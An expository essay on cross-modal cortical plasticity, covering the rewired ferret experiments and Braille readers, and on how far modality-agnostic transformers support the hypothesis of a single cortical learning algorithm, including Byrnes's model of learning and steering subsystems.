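# Cross-modal cortical plasticity and modality-agnostic neural networks: how far the analogy holds

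## The rewired cortex and the general-purpose network

In cross-modal plasticity, a part of the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain) that normally serves one sense comes to respond to another. Neuroscientists have found such changes in animals whose nerves they rerouted soon after birth, in animals that lost their sight early, and in people who went blind as children. A modality is a kind of input, such as sight or hearing for a brain, or a type of data for an artificial neural network. Since about 2020 engineers have trained one family of networks, the transformer, on text, images and audio while leaving the main body of the network much the same.

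Some neuroscientists and AI researchers connect the two bodies of work by arguing that the cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm on whatever signals reach it. They think the success of transformers makes this more plausible. Some also argue that other, innate structures supply the brain's goals. How much of this follows depends on what the animal experiments found, how a transformer handles different inputs, and what "one algorithm" means, since the phrase can refer to several things and one can be true without the others.

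### Cortical areas and Mountcastle's proposal

*Against cortical reorganisation*, a critical review of the plasticity literature, distinguishes anatomical areas of the cortex by their molecular properties, the arrangement of their cells, and their connections, both internal and with the rest of the brain. Gene expression sets an area's identity, and electrical activity during early development modifies it.

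Signals from the eyes enter the cortex mainly through primary visual cortex (V1), and signals from the ears enter through primary auditory cortex (A1). Both kinds of signal first pass through the thalamus, a mass of grey matter deep in the brain, which relays visual signals through the lateral geniculate nucleus and auditory signals through the medial geniculate nucleus.

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all areas of the cortex perform the same basic operation. Jeff Hawkins retells the argument in his popular book *On Intelligence*, and *How uniform is the neocortex?*, an essay written with AI forecasting in mind, quotes the book at length. Mountcastle inferred the shared operation from anatomy. The same layers, cell types and connections recur across the cortex, and the differences between regions are often so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them.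 He argued that a region is visual or motor because of what it connects to, that genes specify those connections, and that the connections also explain the small visible differences between regions.

Similar appearance is weak evidence of similar function on its own, since two pieces of tissue can look alike and compute different things. But if the proposal is right that connections make an area visual, then an area that normally handles sound should become largely visual when signals from the eye reach it early enough in development.

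### Leading the eye's signals into auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur, Preston Garraghty and Anna Roe reported in 1988 that they had produced this situation in ferrets. They built on earlier work in hamsters, which *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* (Desgent and Ptito, 2012) reviews. Gerald Schneider had found that when he damaged one of the retina's usual targets at birth, the surviving retinal fibres grew into relays that normally receive little or no visual input.

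One day after a ferret is born, the surgeon destroys its superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that normally receives many fibres from the retina. The surgeon also cuts the fibres that carry signals from the ear to the medial geniculate nucleus, the auditory relay in the thalamus. Retinal fibres that have lost a target then grow into this relay, and their signals travel on to A1 along its usual outgoing fibres. The operation leaves the cortex and the path from thalamus to cortex intact. At this age the fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortex proper, so A1 develops from the start under activity from the eye.

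*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) gives the fullest account of what A1 becomes after rewiring. The researchers used 17 adult ferrets, six rewired as newborns and 11 normal. In four of the rewired ferrets, they filmed the exposed surface of A1 while the animal looked at stripes at different angles. Active tissue reflects slightly less light, so the film showed where A1 was responding.

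The angles matter because each cell in V1 responds best to edges at one particular orientation, and cells tuned to the same orientation are grouped in small domains. Domains for all the orientations meet at points called pinwheel centres. Normal auditory cortex has no such arrangement, and in two unoperated ferrets the stripes produced no measurable response in A1.

In the rewired animals, A1 contained orientation domains and pinwheels. Electrode recordings from 42 cells in rewired A1 and 48 in normal V1 showed no statistically significant difference in how sharply the cells were tuned, and average firing rates were similar, at about 14 spikes a second. The orientation map in rewired A1 was cruder, however. It had about 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in V1, and its domains were larger and less regularly spaced.

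The connections within the rewired cortex had also shifted much of the way from an auditory pattern towards a visual one. V1 has long horizontal fibres that link patches of cells with similar orientation preferences. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at a single point, it marked about 12 patches of connected cells in V1, 12 in rewired A1 and four in normal A1. The patches in rewired A1 spread in the same direction as in V1, at right angles to the usual direction in A1, and tended to link regions with similar orientation preferences. However, they were larger and less evenly spaced than in V1.

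Why it stopped is less clear. The paper interprets the remaining differences as a sign that activity can change a cortical area only so much. It also notes that most of the retinal cells that reach A1 after the operation belong to a different class from those that supply V1, so some of the disorder could come from the signal rather than the tissue. With only four imaged animals, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

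### What the ferrets could see

Finding cells tuned to stripes does not show that an animal sees with them. According to a Georgia State University page about the laboratory of Sarah Pallas, who took part in the behavioural study, physiologists had supposed that activity in a given sensory area always produces the same kind of sensation. For example, pressing gently on a closed eyelid makes a person see flashes of light, although the stimulus is pressure. If so, a ferret with eye signals in its auditory cortex should hear the light.

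Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this in 2000 with ferrets rewired in one hemisphere only. *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, a philosophical paper by Hurley and Noë, describes the design. The ferrets learned to give one response to a light and another to a sound, and all the training stimuli went to the normal hemisphere. The experimenters then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served. The ferrets had never learned a response for that pathway, so their choice indicated whether they took the stimulus for a light or a sound. They responded as they did to lights.

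Lesions then linked the behaviour to the rewired cortex. *Against cortical reorganisation* reports that destroying the normal visual relay made no significant difference to performance, while destroying the rewired auditory cortex nearly abolished the response to light but spared the response to sound. Similarly, Desgent and Ptito report that rewired hamsters without a visual cortex learned visual tasks as well as normal animals did, but lost the ability when they lost their auditory cortex.

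The rewired ferrets' vision was still well below normal. They could tell gratings with different stripe widths apart, but their acuity was lower than that of the normal visual pathway. The main test measured only whether they could detect a light and treat it as a light. No test required them to use the orientation tuning that made their cortical maps striking, and critics of the evidence have emphasized this gap. Later work by Yuting Mao in Pallas's laboratory found that the hearing functions left in the rewired cortex were impaired. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur described the rewired cortex as having "less graceful organization" than V1 and said that the environment does not write on a blank slate.

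### Braille and the visual cortex

The best-known human evidence comes from blind people who read Braille. *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (Laurence and Margolis, 2015) summarises the two main studies. In one, Sadato and colleagues in 1996 scanned the brains of people who had gone blind early in life while they made fine distinctions by touch. Activity in their visual cortex rose, whereas it fell in sighted people doing comparable tasks.

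Activity in a scan can be a by-product, so the next step was to interfere with it. In 1997 Cohen and colleagues applied magnetic pulses through the skull to briefly disrupt the cortex beneath. When they targeted the visual cortex, early-blind readers had trouble identifying Braille characters and embossed Roman letters, while sighted people's sense of touch was unaffected. Hurley and Noë add that the blind readers described disturbances of touch, such as dots that seemed to be missing or added, or patterns that made no sense.

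Surgery determined the route of the new input in the ferrets, but touch reaches a blind reader's visual cortex without surgery. Desgent and Ptito describe two possible routes for early blindness in general. New connections may form below the cortex, so that signals from another sense enter through the visual relay in the thalamus. Or links between cortical areas, some of which are present but inactive in everyone, may grow stronger when the eyes stop sending signals. If the second is right, a blind reader's visual cortex is making heavier use of an input it already had, which is a smaller change than the surgery made in the ferrets.

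### One image patch and one word in a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the fixed plan of that calculation, which sets the number of layers, how they connect and what operations they perform. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer architecture in 2017 for translating text. A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers, all of the same length. Each vector represents one token, a unit of input.

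Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog followed by the caption "a brown dog". Software cuts the photograph into squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a square that shows the dog's ear amounts to 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a grid of weights (a matrix) and obtains a vector of its own working length, perhaps 1,000 numbers. The caption takes another way in. A program splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and for the piece "dog" the network looks up a row in a table, which also holds 1,000 numbers. Each vector also receives some information about its position. From here on the ear and the word have the same form, and the layers that follow contain no separate branch for pictures. (How much work these entry steps do varies a lot between systems.)

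The first half of a layer is attention, the operation that lets one token draw information from others. The layer multiplies each token's vector x by three weight matrices, which give three new vectors:

q = Qx (the query), k = Kx (the key), v = Vx (the value)

The matrices Q, K and V are the same for the ear and for the word. To update "dog", the layer compares the query of "dog" with the key of each token it may draw on. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of d, the length of the key. It then turns these scores into shares that add up to one:

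share of token j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

If there were only three tokens to draw on, with scores of 2 for the ear patch, 1 for "brown" and 0 for a patch of grass, the shares would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer mixes the three value vectors in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector for "dog", which now includes some information from the ear patch. The layer repeats the calculation for the ear patch, using that patch's own query, and the result might draw mostly on the patches around it. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on those before it, so image patches that come before the word cannot draw on it. Real layers run several such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices.

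In the second half of the layer, each vector x goes separately through a small network with two more matrices, A and B. The layer computes Ax, sets the negative entries to zero or close to it, multiplies the result by B, and adds this to x. A and B are again the same for both tokens, so the results differ because the vectors differ. A large model stacks dozens of these layers, which have the same structure but different weights.

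The weights start out random, and the network's output is useless. Training changes this by means of an objective, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, for instance how little probability it gave to the token that came next. For every weight w, the training program works out how the objective L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

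new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over a very large number of examples. The formula has no term for modality, so if the network gives "dog" too low a probability after the picture and "a brown", the correction changes the matrices that processed both the picture and the words.

### Four things that can be the same

In a transformer, one can ask separately whether two modalities share a learning rule, an architecture, a set of weights or internal representations. The learning rule is the formula just given. If one transformer is trained on text and another, with identical layers, on recorded speech, they share a learning rule and an architecture, but their corresponding weights need not be equal. A single network trained on two modalities uses the same weights for both. Even then, the representations, meaning the patterns of activity that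 inputs produce inside the network, can differ between modalities. For example, the vector for a picture of a dog may be very different from the vector for the word, although the same matrices produced both. Conversely, two networks with different weights may arrange their representations in similar ways, with dogs close to wolves and far from bridges in each.

The brain has rough counterparts to all four. The weights correspond to the strengths of synapses, the connections between cells, and the learning rule corresponds to whatever process makes experience strengthen some synapses and weaken others. The architecture is the layout of layers, cell types and long-range connections. Mountcastle's phrase "same basic operation" does not specify which of these he meant. His anatomical evidence was about architecture, but the AI writers who cite him tend to mean the learning rule.

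The ferret experiments bear most directly on architecture. A1 kept its position and its incoming fibres from the thalamus, and this auditory layout was good enough for sharp orientation tuning and simple sight. The experimenters' conclusions were also mainly about architecture. Georgia State University takes the result to mean that circuits in different cortical areas are very similar. Roe, in the interview *On curiosity, neuroscience, and building interdisciplinary bridges*, says the work made her think that cortical columns, the repeating vertical groups of cells, are "ubiquitous and adaptable". The cruder map is evidence against a complete match. Part of the layout also depends on activity, since the horizontal fibres grew differently under visual input, so architecture and weights are much harder to separate in the cortex than in a transformer.

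The evidence for the learning rule is indirect, because Sharma and colleagues compared adult animals and did not follow synapses as they changed. A single rule at work in both V1 and A1 would explain what they found, and it is probably the simplest explanation of how an auditory area comes to have connections that look visual, but there are alternatives. *How uniform is the neocortex?* raises one before settling on a general learning algorithm: the cortex might carry several built-in programmes, as a stem cell does, with the incoming signal selecting which one runs. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur proposed another in a passage quoted in *Against cortical reorganisation*. The primary sensory areas may simply "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality", in which case auditory cortex already had much of what it needed and learned less than it seems. Sharper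 tuning or better maps do not rule out either alternative. The evidence is also limited to primary sensory areas, while Mountcastle's claim extends to the areas for language and movement, which the ferret experiments did not examine.

When A1 received signals from the eye, it developed orientation domains, as V1 does. This is a similarity between two areas processing the same modality, so it gives no reason to think that either area represents a sight and the matching sound in the same way.

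The experiments could show least about shared weights. The surgeons cut off A1's normal input on the first day of life, before it had learned anything from sound, and its connections then formed under visual activity. The closest parallel in machines is a new copy of an architecture trained on images from the start. A network that has already learned text and then receives images is more like an animal whose auditory cortex had processed sound for years before it received visual signals. Some of the Braille readers are closer to this second case. Laurence and Margolis note that the 1996 study counted anyone who had lost their sight before the age of seven as early-blind, so a few of the readers may have had several years of vision before touch took on its larger role.

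## The case that machine learning supports a single cortical algorithm

The idea of a single cortical algorithm was first used to argue about how machines should be built. In *On Intelligence* (2004), the technology entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins used Mountcastle's proposal to criticise how engineers worked. Vision researchers wrote programs that handled edges, textures and three-dimensional shapes, while language researchers wrote programs based on rules of grammar. Hawkins argued that if every part of the cortex performs the same operation, the brain solves neither problem this way, and programs designed around one sense were likely to fail.

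Hawkins cited the rewired ferrets and a study of rats. Experimenters had moved pieces of the rats' visual cortex, around the time of birth, to a region that normally handles touch, and the moved tissue went on to process touch. He added that the eye, the ear and the skin all send the brain the same kind of electrical pulse. The cortex therefore receives only patterns of pulses, and one method for finding structure in patterns could in principle serve every sense.

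The forum post *Even when contrarians win, they lose* describes an interview in which Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, credits Hawkins with publicising this "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. Ng says the hypothesis drew him, as a young researcher, towards work that might lead to general AI.

### Ng's case for learned features

In *Deep Learning* (2013), a set of slides for a talk, Ng applied the hypothesis to the problem of designing features, the informative quantities that a program computes from raw data. Software that sorts photographs into motorbikes and other things does badly when it works directly from pixels, and better when it uses features such as whether the picture contains handlebars. At the time, experts designed most features by hand, separately for images, audio and text, and Ng complained that this was slow and difficult. He then showed two rewiring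 experiments, the one with ferrets and a 1989 study in which Métin and Frost directed signals from hamsters' eyes to the cortex for touch. If one piece of cortex can learn to process whatever signals it receives, a program might also be able to learn its own features.

One method he proposed was sparse coding. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels is a list of 196 brightness values. The program learns a dictionary of basic patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and describes each patch x as a weighted sum of them:

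x ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₖφₖ

The program chooses the patterns so that nearly all the weights a can be zero. In one of Ng's examples, the dictionary had 64 patterns, and three were enough to describe a patch. When the program learns from photographs, most of the patterns are short edges at various angles, much like the stimuli that V1 cells respond to most strongly. Other researchers had applied the same method to recorded sound, and it learned a dictionary of short waveforms.

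Ng also had results from a much larger network, which his colleagues had trained for a week on 10 million images from YouTube, using 16,000 processor cores. It sorted photographs into about 20,000 categories with 19.2% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for the best earlier system. Some critics thought programmers should build their own knowledge of images or language into such systems. Ng replied that machine-learning researchers and linguists had had a similar debate some 20 years earlier, and he evidently thought the machine-learning side had won.

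### Fitting one algorithm to three senses

Ng's group had by then also argued in the other direction. In 2011 Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, asked whether a single learning algorithm could reproduce the responses of cells in V1, A1 and the primary cortex for touch. They ran each of five existing algorithms, including sparse coding, on photographs, recordings of speech and natural sounds, and touch data. They made the touch data themselves by having volunteers in blue latex gloves grip objects dusted with white powder, then photographing the gloves to see where each object had touched the hand.

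All five algorithms developed units that broadly resembled the cells in each area. Units trained on grips, for instance, mostly covered part of a single finger, and those on the palm covered larger patches, as in the monkey cortex. The team also copied an experiment in which surgeons had joined two fingers of a monkey's hand, after which many cells responded to both fingers. When the researchers fused the same two fingers of the gloves, the algorithms learned units that spanned both. Some properties did not match. In the auditory models, for example, units responded best to slow changes in a sound, whereas real cells respond best to intermediate rates.

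Saxe and colleagues concluded that one learning process could in principle operate throughout the primary sensory areas, and they offered this as a possible explanation of the rewired ferrets. The matches for hearing and touch are stronger evidence than the match with V1, because the researchers had chosen algorithms that already found edges in photographs. But five different algorithms did about equally well, so it is hard to infer a shared algorithm from similar cells in two areas. As the researchers note, different mechanisms could produce similar cells as long as each represents its input with few active units.

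### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* extends the idea to the whole brain. Cannell thinks people learn all their significant mental algorithms. They inherit the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits. The essay opposes the view, which it associates with the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby, that the mind is a collection of inherited programmes, each evolved for one problem such as recognising faces or watching for predators. Cannell defines an untrained universal learning machine as having three parts: a starting bias towards some models of the world, an initial measure of what counts as good, and a learning procedure.

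Cannell argues partly from the size of the genome. In a brain with a thousand neurons or fewer, genes can specify every connection. Human V1 alone has about 200 million neurons by his figure, and the genome is too small to list all their connections. It has to encode a simple pattern of tissue and repeat it, which leaves most of the detail to learning. Cannell admits that such considerations are difficult to quantify. The argument also doesn't settle whether the genome adjusts the pattern from one area to the next.

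Cannell's direct evidence comes from the ferrets and from blind people who find objects by clicking and listening to the echoes, which they process partly in their visual cortex. He counts the success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as "indirect support". Researchers had known how to train neural networks since the 1980s, but the networks handled only small problems and no theory suggested that larger ones would do better. By 2015, simple learning methods on fast hardware led the field in image recognition, speech recognition and Atari games. In the discussion below the essay, Cannell says this success shows how the cortex could work.

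That claim is reasonable, but Cannell goes further. He writes that many different learning algorithms can reproduce the features and connections of the cortex, and he calls this "a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis". The work of Saxe and colleagues counts against that conclusion. If many algorithms produce the same features, nobody can tell from the features whether the cortex uses one algorithm or several.

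### Zhu's argument from simplicity

In *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020), Alex Zhu starts with the stem-cell alternative, in which each patch of cortex has several innate programmes and its input activates one of them. A1 would become visual after rewiring whether it worked this way or ran a general learning algorithm, so the ferret experiments cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses.

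The board game Go is harder to explain with innate programmes. Nobody inherits a programme for it, yet strong players can often see a good move at a glance. Someone who believes in innate programmes has to suppose that the brain builds such skills from a mixture of abilities that evolved for other purposes. Zhu used to think this was the most likely explanation. Intuitive pattern recognition seemed to him the most mysterious part of intelligence, and he expected that recognising images, producing sentences and playing Go might each need separate, arbitrarily complex machinery.

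Deep learning changed his mind. Engineers used one general method, training a network on a lot of data through many small corrections to its weights, to match or beat people at classifying images, synthesising speech and playing Go. Go surprised him most. Unlike recognising a picture, judging a Go position takes high-level strategy, and a small change on the board can reverse the judgement.

One objection is that AlphaGo, the program DeepMind used to beat the leading human players, also searched through future moves. Zhu answers it with figures for a later version, AlphaGo Zero. The full program reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Its network alone, choosing moves from the look of the board without search, reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the early AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion 5–0.

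Zhu argues that because general learners able to do such varied work exist, it is more plausible than it was before that the cortex is one. He also thinks a single general learner is the simplest explanation of how the cortex handles so many kinds of input. He does not conclude that the cortex works like an artificial network.

The argument from simplicity is stronger in some cases than in others. The stem-cell hypothesis requires few extra assumptions to explain the ferrets, because on that view an animal that sees and hears would need programmes for both anyway, and every cell in A1 already contains the whole genome. It requires a good deal more to explain Braille and Go, because evolution supplied no programme for either.

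In Open Philanthropy's *A lightly-edited email conversation* from 2016, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone distinguishes three things that cortical areas might share: a computation, a learning rule and an interface for communicating with one another. He thought a shared computation was the least plausible and a shared interface the most plausible. Zhu argues for a shared learning rule.

Readers of the essay also questioned how general the "single general method" was. Zhu describes it as a standard toolkit, most of it dating from the 1990s, whose users spend most of their time on details. A commenter on *How uniform is the neocortex?* replied that the details are hard to find and determine whether a system works at all. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, relied on two techniques published only in 2010 and 2012. The spread of transformers has since weakened this objection, because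 engineers now use one architecture for tasks that used to need several.

According to Zhu, the whole argument is only as strong as the likeness between human intuition and what he calls "artificial intuition". The generality of networks is very informative about the cortex if the two are deeply alike, but not if networks do something different in kind or capture only a small part of what people do. He noted that experts disagreed. Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, had called it a "wild oversimplification" of a cortex with hundreds of distinct areas, while Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had long thought that similar networks might replicate what the cortex does. Zhu considered the likeness deep but left his reasons for later essays, so he did not defend the argument's most important premise.

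### What transformers may share with the brain

The neuroscientists Ohmae and Ohmae (2025) make a more detailed case for the likeness in *The brain-AI convergence*. They compare transformers with the neocortex, the largest part of the human cortex, and with the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for its role in movement. They find three mechanisms that brains and recent AI systems share.

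The most basic mechanism is learning from prediction errors. The system predicts its next input, compares its prediction with the actual input, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. This builds a world model, an internal simulation of whatever produces the input. Ohmae and Ohmae argue that one circuit uses this model to predict, understand and generate. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next word in existing texts, and writes by adding its predicted word to the text and predicting again. The remaining mechanism lets a system adapt to a new task without retraining. Ohmae and Ohmae attribute this to attention combined with "mixture of experts", a design in which a network switches between specialised subnetworks. They compare it to the way the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, seems to select among specialised regions.

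Most of their evidence for the neocortex comes from recordings of people listening to language. Activity in the language areas reflects predictions of the next word and the errors in those predictions. It resembles the internal activity of GPT models, which learn by predicting the next word, more closely than that of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. In the higher language areas, the signals from a transformer's attention step fit the recorded activity best. Understanding and producing speech use largely overlapping regions, and some single neurons in the prefrontal cortex take part in both.

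One model of the cerebellum is a three-layer network with feedback connections, laid out like the cerebellum's own circuit, in which each of the 3,000 input units stands for one word. It was trained only to predict the next word, but its middle layer also learned to sort words into subjects, verbs and objects. This fits with evidence that one part of the human cerebellum handles both word prediction and grammar. The model supports the idea of learning by prediction, but because it has no attention mechanism, it adds no evidence that brains resemble transformers in particular.

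Ohmae and Ohmae also list differences between transformers and the cortex. A transformer takes in a whole passage at once, while the cortex receives words one at a time and has many internal loops. They consider this minor, since one can redraw any looped network as a longer one without loops. In the theory of the cortex they favour, each level produces and uses its own prediction errors, whereas an artificial network typically computes an error at its output and passes corrections back through the layers. People also learn from far fewer examples than artificial networks do.

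The difference in how errors travel matters for the single-algorithm claim because two systems can both learn to predict while adjusting their connections by different rules. The comparison therefore supports something closer to a shared objective than a shared learning rule. The recordings are also weaker evidence than they first appear. Ohmae and Ohmae mention that a transformer's signals are already considerably similar to those of the language cortex before any training. They see this as a hint that large circuits contain useful subnetworks from the start, but it also means that some of the resemblance does not come from learning. They also assume that the neocortex is roughly uniform, without testing it. If it is, their theory may explain how it performs so many functions.

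### Whether the argument is circular

If engineers copied a feature from a theory of the brain, its presence in a machine is not evidence for that theory. Cannell writes in his essay that Hawkins's account of the ferrets spread the idea of a single cortical algorithm among AI researchers and probably helped set the stage for deep learning, but he also cites the success of deep learning in support of that idea. Similarly, Ohmae and Ohmae report that engineers designed transformers with reference to attention in the neocortex, and they also count attention among the features that brains and machines share.

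The idea's origin did not guarantee that the machine would work. Neural networks had disappointed people for years. According to *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, Hawkins's own methods followed the cortex more closely but did less well than less biological ones. If networks had continued to need hand-made features for each modality, sceptics would have had good reason to count that against general learners, so the opposite result should count in favour of such learners. The ferret experiments could not have provided this evidence, because a rewired A1 did not show that a simple learning rule could master speech or Go. Engineers also did not take everything from the brain. Ohmae and Ohmae say that the move to next-word prediction owed nothing to neuroscientific theories of language, and that its success led neuroscientists to look for the same process in the cortex.

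The argument does become circular if someone uses cortical uniformity to meet Zhu's condition. They would be arguing that networks resemble the cortex because both are general, and that the cortex is general because networks resemble it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks the cortex is largely uniform, avoids this in the comments on *How uniform is the neocortex?*. He considers both the cortex and artificial networks general, but says he reached the two conclusions independently of each other. He also thinks their algorithms differ a good deal. In his view, the cortex searches through possible explanations for one that fits its input, and it does not use backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to correct each of a network's weights. (A year later he added that he had become fairly convinced that the cortex learns partly from errors.) Someone who thinks the algorithms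 differ this much can still conclude from machine learning that general learners are possible, but has to argue for a uniform cortex mainly from biology.

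## The case for a general learner with goals supplied from outside it

Byrnes argues from biology, using a model of the whole brain that he set out in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a 2022 series of posts last revised in January 2026. In this model, most of the brain starts out useless and has to learn everything it does. A small, mostly innate part supplies reflexes, drives and the signals that train the rest. Byrnes brings transformers into the argument at only one point, and his model could be right even if different parts of the cortex ran different algorithms.

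### Learning from scratch

In the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes says that a system learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more than chance would, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. A network with random weights fits this definition. So does a blank flash drive, since nobody can get information out of it before putting some in. Byrnes suggests that neuroscientists think of the cortex as a kind of memory. The ability to recall things is very useful, but not on the first day, when there is nothing to recall. (He often writes "useless at birth", and admits that this is a simplification because a fetus can already learn in the womb.)

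The definition concerns only what the system can do at the start, so the cortex can meet it without being a blank slate. The genome can specify how experience changes connections, how the tissue computes an output from what it has learned, and how its parts connect on a large scale. It can also determine settings such as the learning rate (the η in the training formula for a transformer), which may differ between areas and change with age. None of this has to be simple. Byrnes says the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch.

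Even behaviour that seems innate can involve such learning. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge from birth how good a song is but has no instructions for singing one. A learning system could find out how to sing by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with much the same song.

Plasticity covers any lasting change in the brain, not only learning from scratch. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger and other drives, makes mice more aggressive if they keep winning fights. Byrnes likens this circuit to a counter in a computer program. A learning algorithm adjusts many quantities, perhaps millions, and would probably work better with more of them. The counter adjusts only one or a few, and it is hard to say what enlarging it would mean. The same chemical process at the synapse could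 underlie both the counter and a learning algorithm.

By this standard, the rewired ferrets look like a case of learning, since many connections in A1 changed, not just one setting. But Byrnes's hypothesis requires that A1 was useless before it learned, and recordings from adults can't show whether it was.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the learning subsystem. They are roughly the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex and helps select actions. By his figures, the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

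*Two subsystems*, the third post in the series, compares the steering subsystem to "business logic", programmers' term for code that implements a business's particular rules, such as which forms a company in Texas must attach to its tax return. An animal needs many such rules, such as getting goosebumps when it is cold. When it is short of food, it feels hungry, its fertility and sensitivity to pain fall, and its cortex starts to receive a reward for finding something to eat.

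Rewards of this sort explain the name "steering". Byrnes thinks that people and squirrels have broadly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek social status. He attributes most of the difference to the training signals that the steering subsystem sends. In the same way, one machine-learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on its data and on what earns a reward. (Linking innate signals to learned concepts such as debt or popularity takes a further mechanism.)

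The model also explains why the brain processes the same sense twice. Signals from the eye go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that surgeons destroyed in the ferrets. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, because the shape may be a bird of prey. According to Byrnes, genes could not connect this response to the visual cortex. If that cortex learns from scratch, any neurons that come to represent expanding dark shapes will differ from mouse to mouse, so the innate response needs a detector that is also innate.

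This fits the anatomy well, but the duplication could have another explanation. In an essay on the model for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone notes that the superior colliculus can react before the cortex has finished processing a scene. A fast pathway for emergencies would be useful even if genes fully specified the visual cortex.

### The argument from uniformity

Byrnes thinks that anyone who accepts cortical uniformity should probably also accept that the cortex learns from scratch. His argument goes as follows:

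1. The adult cortex does very different jobs, including vision, hearing, movement, language and planning.
2. All parts of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm.
3. A single learning algorithm can come to do very different jobs if it receives different data and training signals.
4. So the cortex probably learns from scratch.

Transformers support only premise 3 of the argument. Byrnes points out that engineers have trained them to produce text, images, music and robot commands. These are often separate networks with different weights, but the premise requires only a shared learning algorithm. Because premise 3 is a claim that something is possible, a working example is enough to prove it. Premise 1 is uncontroversial. Premise 2 is a claim about brain tissue, so the success of transformers can't establish it.

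Byrnes supports premise 2 with anatomy. Some parts of the cortex have three layers of cells and others have six, and the tissue changes gradually from one kind to the other. He argues that this would be odd if the two kinds ran unrelated algorithms. An engineer can gradually shrink some layers of a neural network until they disappear, and the network will still learn at every stage, whereas a program that sorts lists can't turn by small steps into one that solves logic puzzles while staying useful throughout. His argument depends on gradual changes in anatomy going with gradual changes in computation, which is plausible but hard to check. Byrnes accepts that areas also differ in their wiring and in the shapes of their cells. He treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm, and whether they amount to more than that is a separate dispute.

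Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. Byrnes says he can't see how a uniform cortex could work without learning from scratch, but in the same post he mentions people who believe in "evolutionary pretraining". On their view, the cortex is like an already trained network, because evolution has set its connections so that it does useful things from the start. Each area could then run the same algorithm from a different starting point.

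The transformer example gives no reason to reject this alternative. Engineers often fine-tune a trained transformer, which means training it further on new data. The network has the same architecture and can use the same learning rule as one with random weights, but it is useful before the new training begins. Choosing between the two views requires evidence about the state of the cortex before it learns. Cannell's argument from the size of the genome is relevant because that size limits how many connections evolution could have set individually.

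Uniformity may be a reason to believe that the cortex learns from scratch, but learning from scratch doesn't require uniformity, since a cortex with 50,000 learning algorithms would also do it. If critics showed that cortical areas run quite different algorithms, Byrnes would lose this argument but could still keep the two-part model.

### Newborns and random wiring

If the learning subsystem starts out useless, anything useful that newborns do must come from the steering subsystem, unless they learned it in the womb. In support of this, Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that structures below the cortex seem to control most of what newborns perceive and do. He also cites Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond.

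Byrnes is wary of studies of infants, however. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. Older babies are even harder to interpret, because by three months a baby has been awake for about four million seconds and could have learned a great deal. Better experiments on newborns would still leave open whether a cortex that does little at birth is waiting to learn or maturing on an innate schedule, as the reproductive system does until puberty.

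The argument from random wiring is more direct. In several places, the brain sends signals through tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix them in many different combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Byrnes thinks chance determines which nearby signals each granule cell receives. Like Cannell, he thinks the genome is too small to specify so many connections, and he notes that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of their equivalent cells. If he is right, evolution can't have pretrained the next cells in line to interpret these mixtures, so wherever such wiring occurs, those cells have to learn.

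The case is weaker for the cortex than for the cerebellum. In the comments on the post, a reader who knows neuroscience objects that the sensory areas contain orderly maps, so neighbouring granule cells carry similar signals, and that their connections to the layers above are not random. The reader adds that cortical cells are already tuned to orientation in animals that have never seen anything. Byrnes asks whether this is true without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that the retina produces by itself early in development. It seems not to be, since the reader answers that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as much as being born without eyes.

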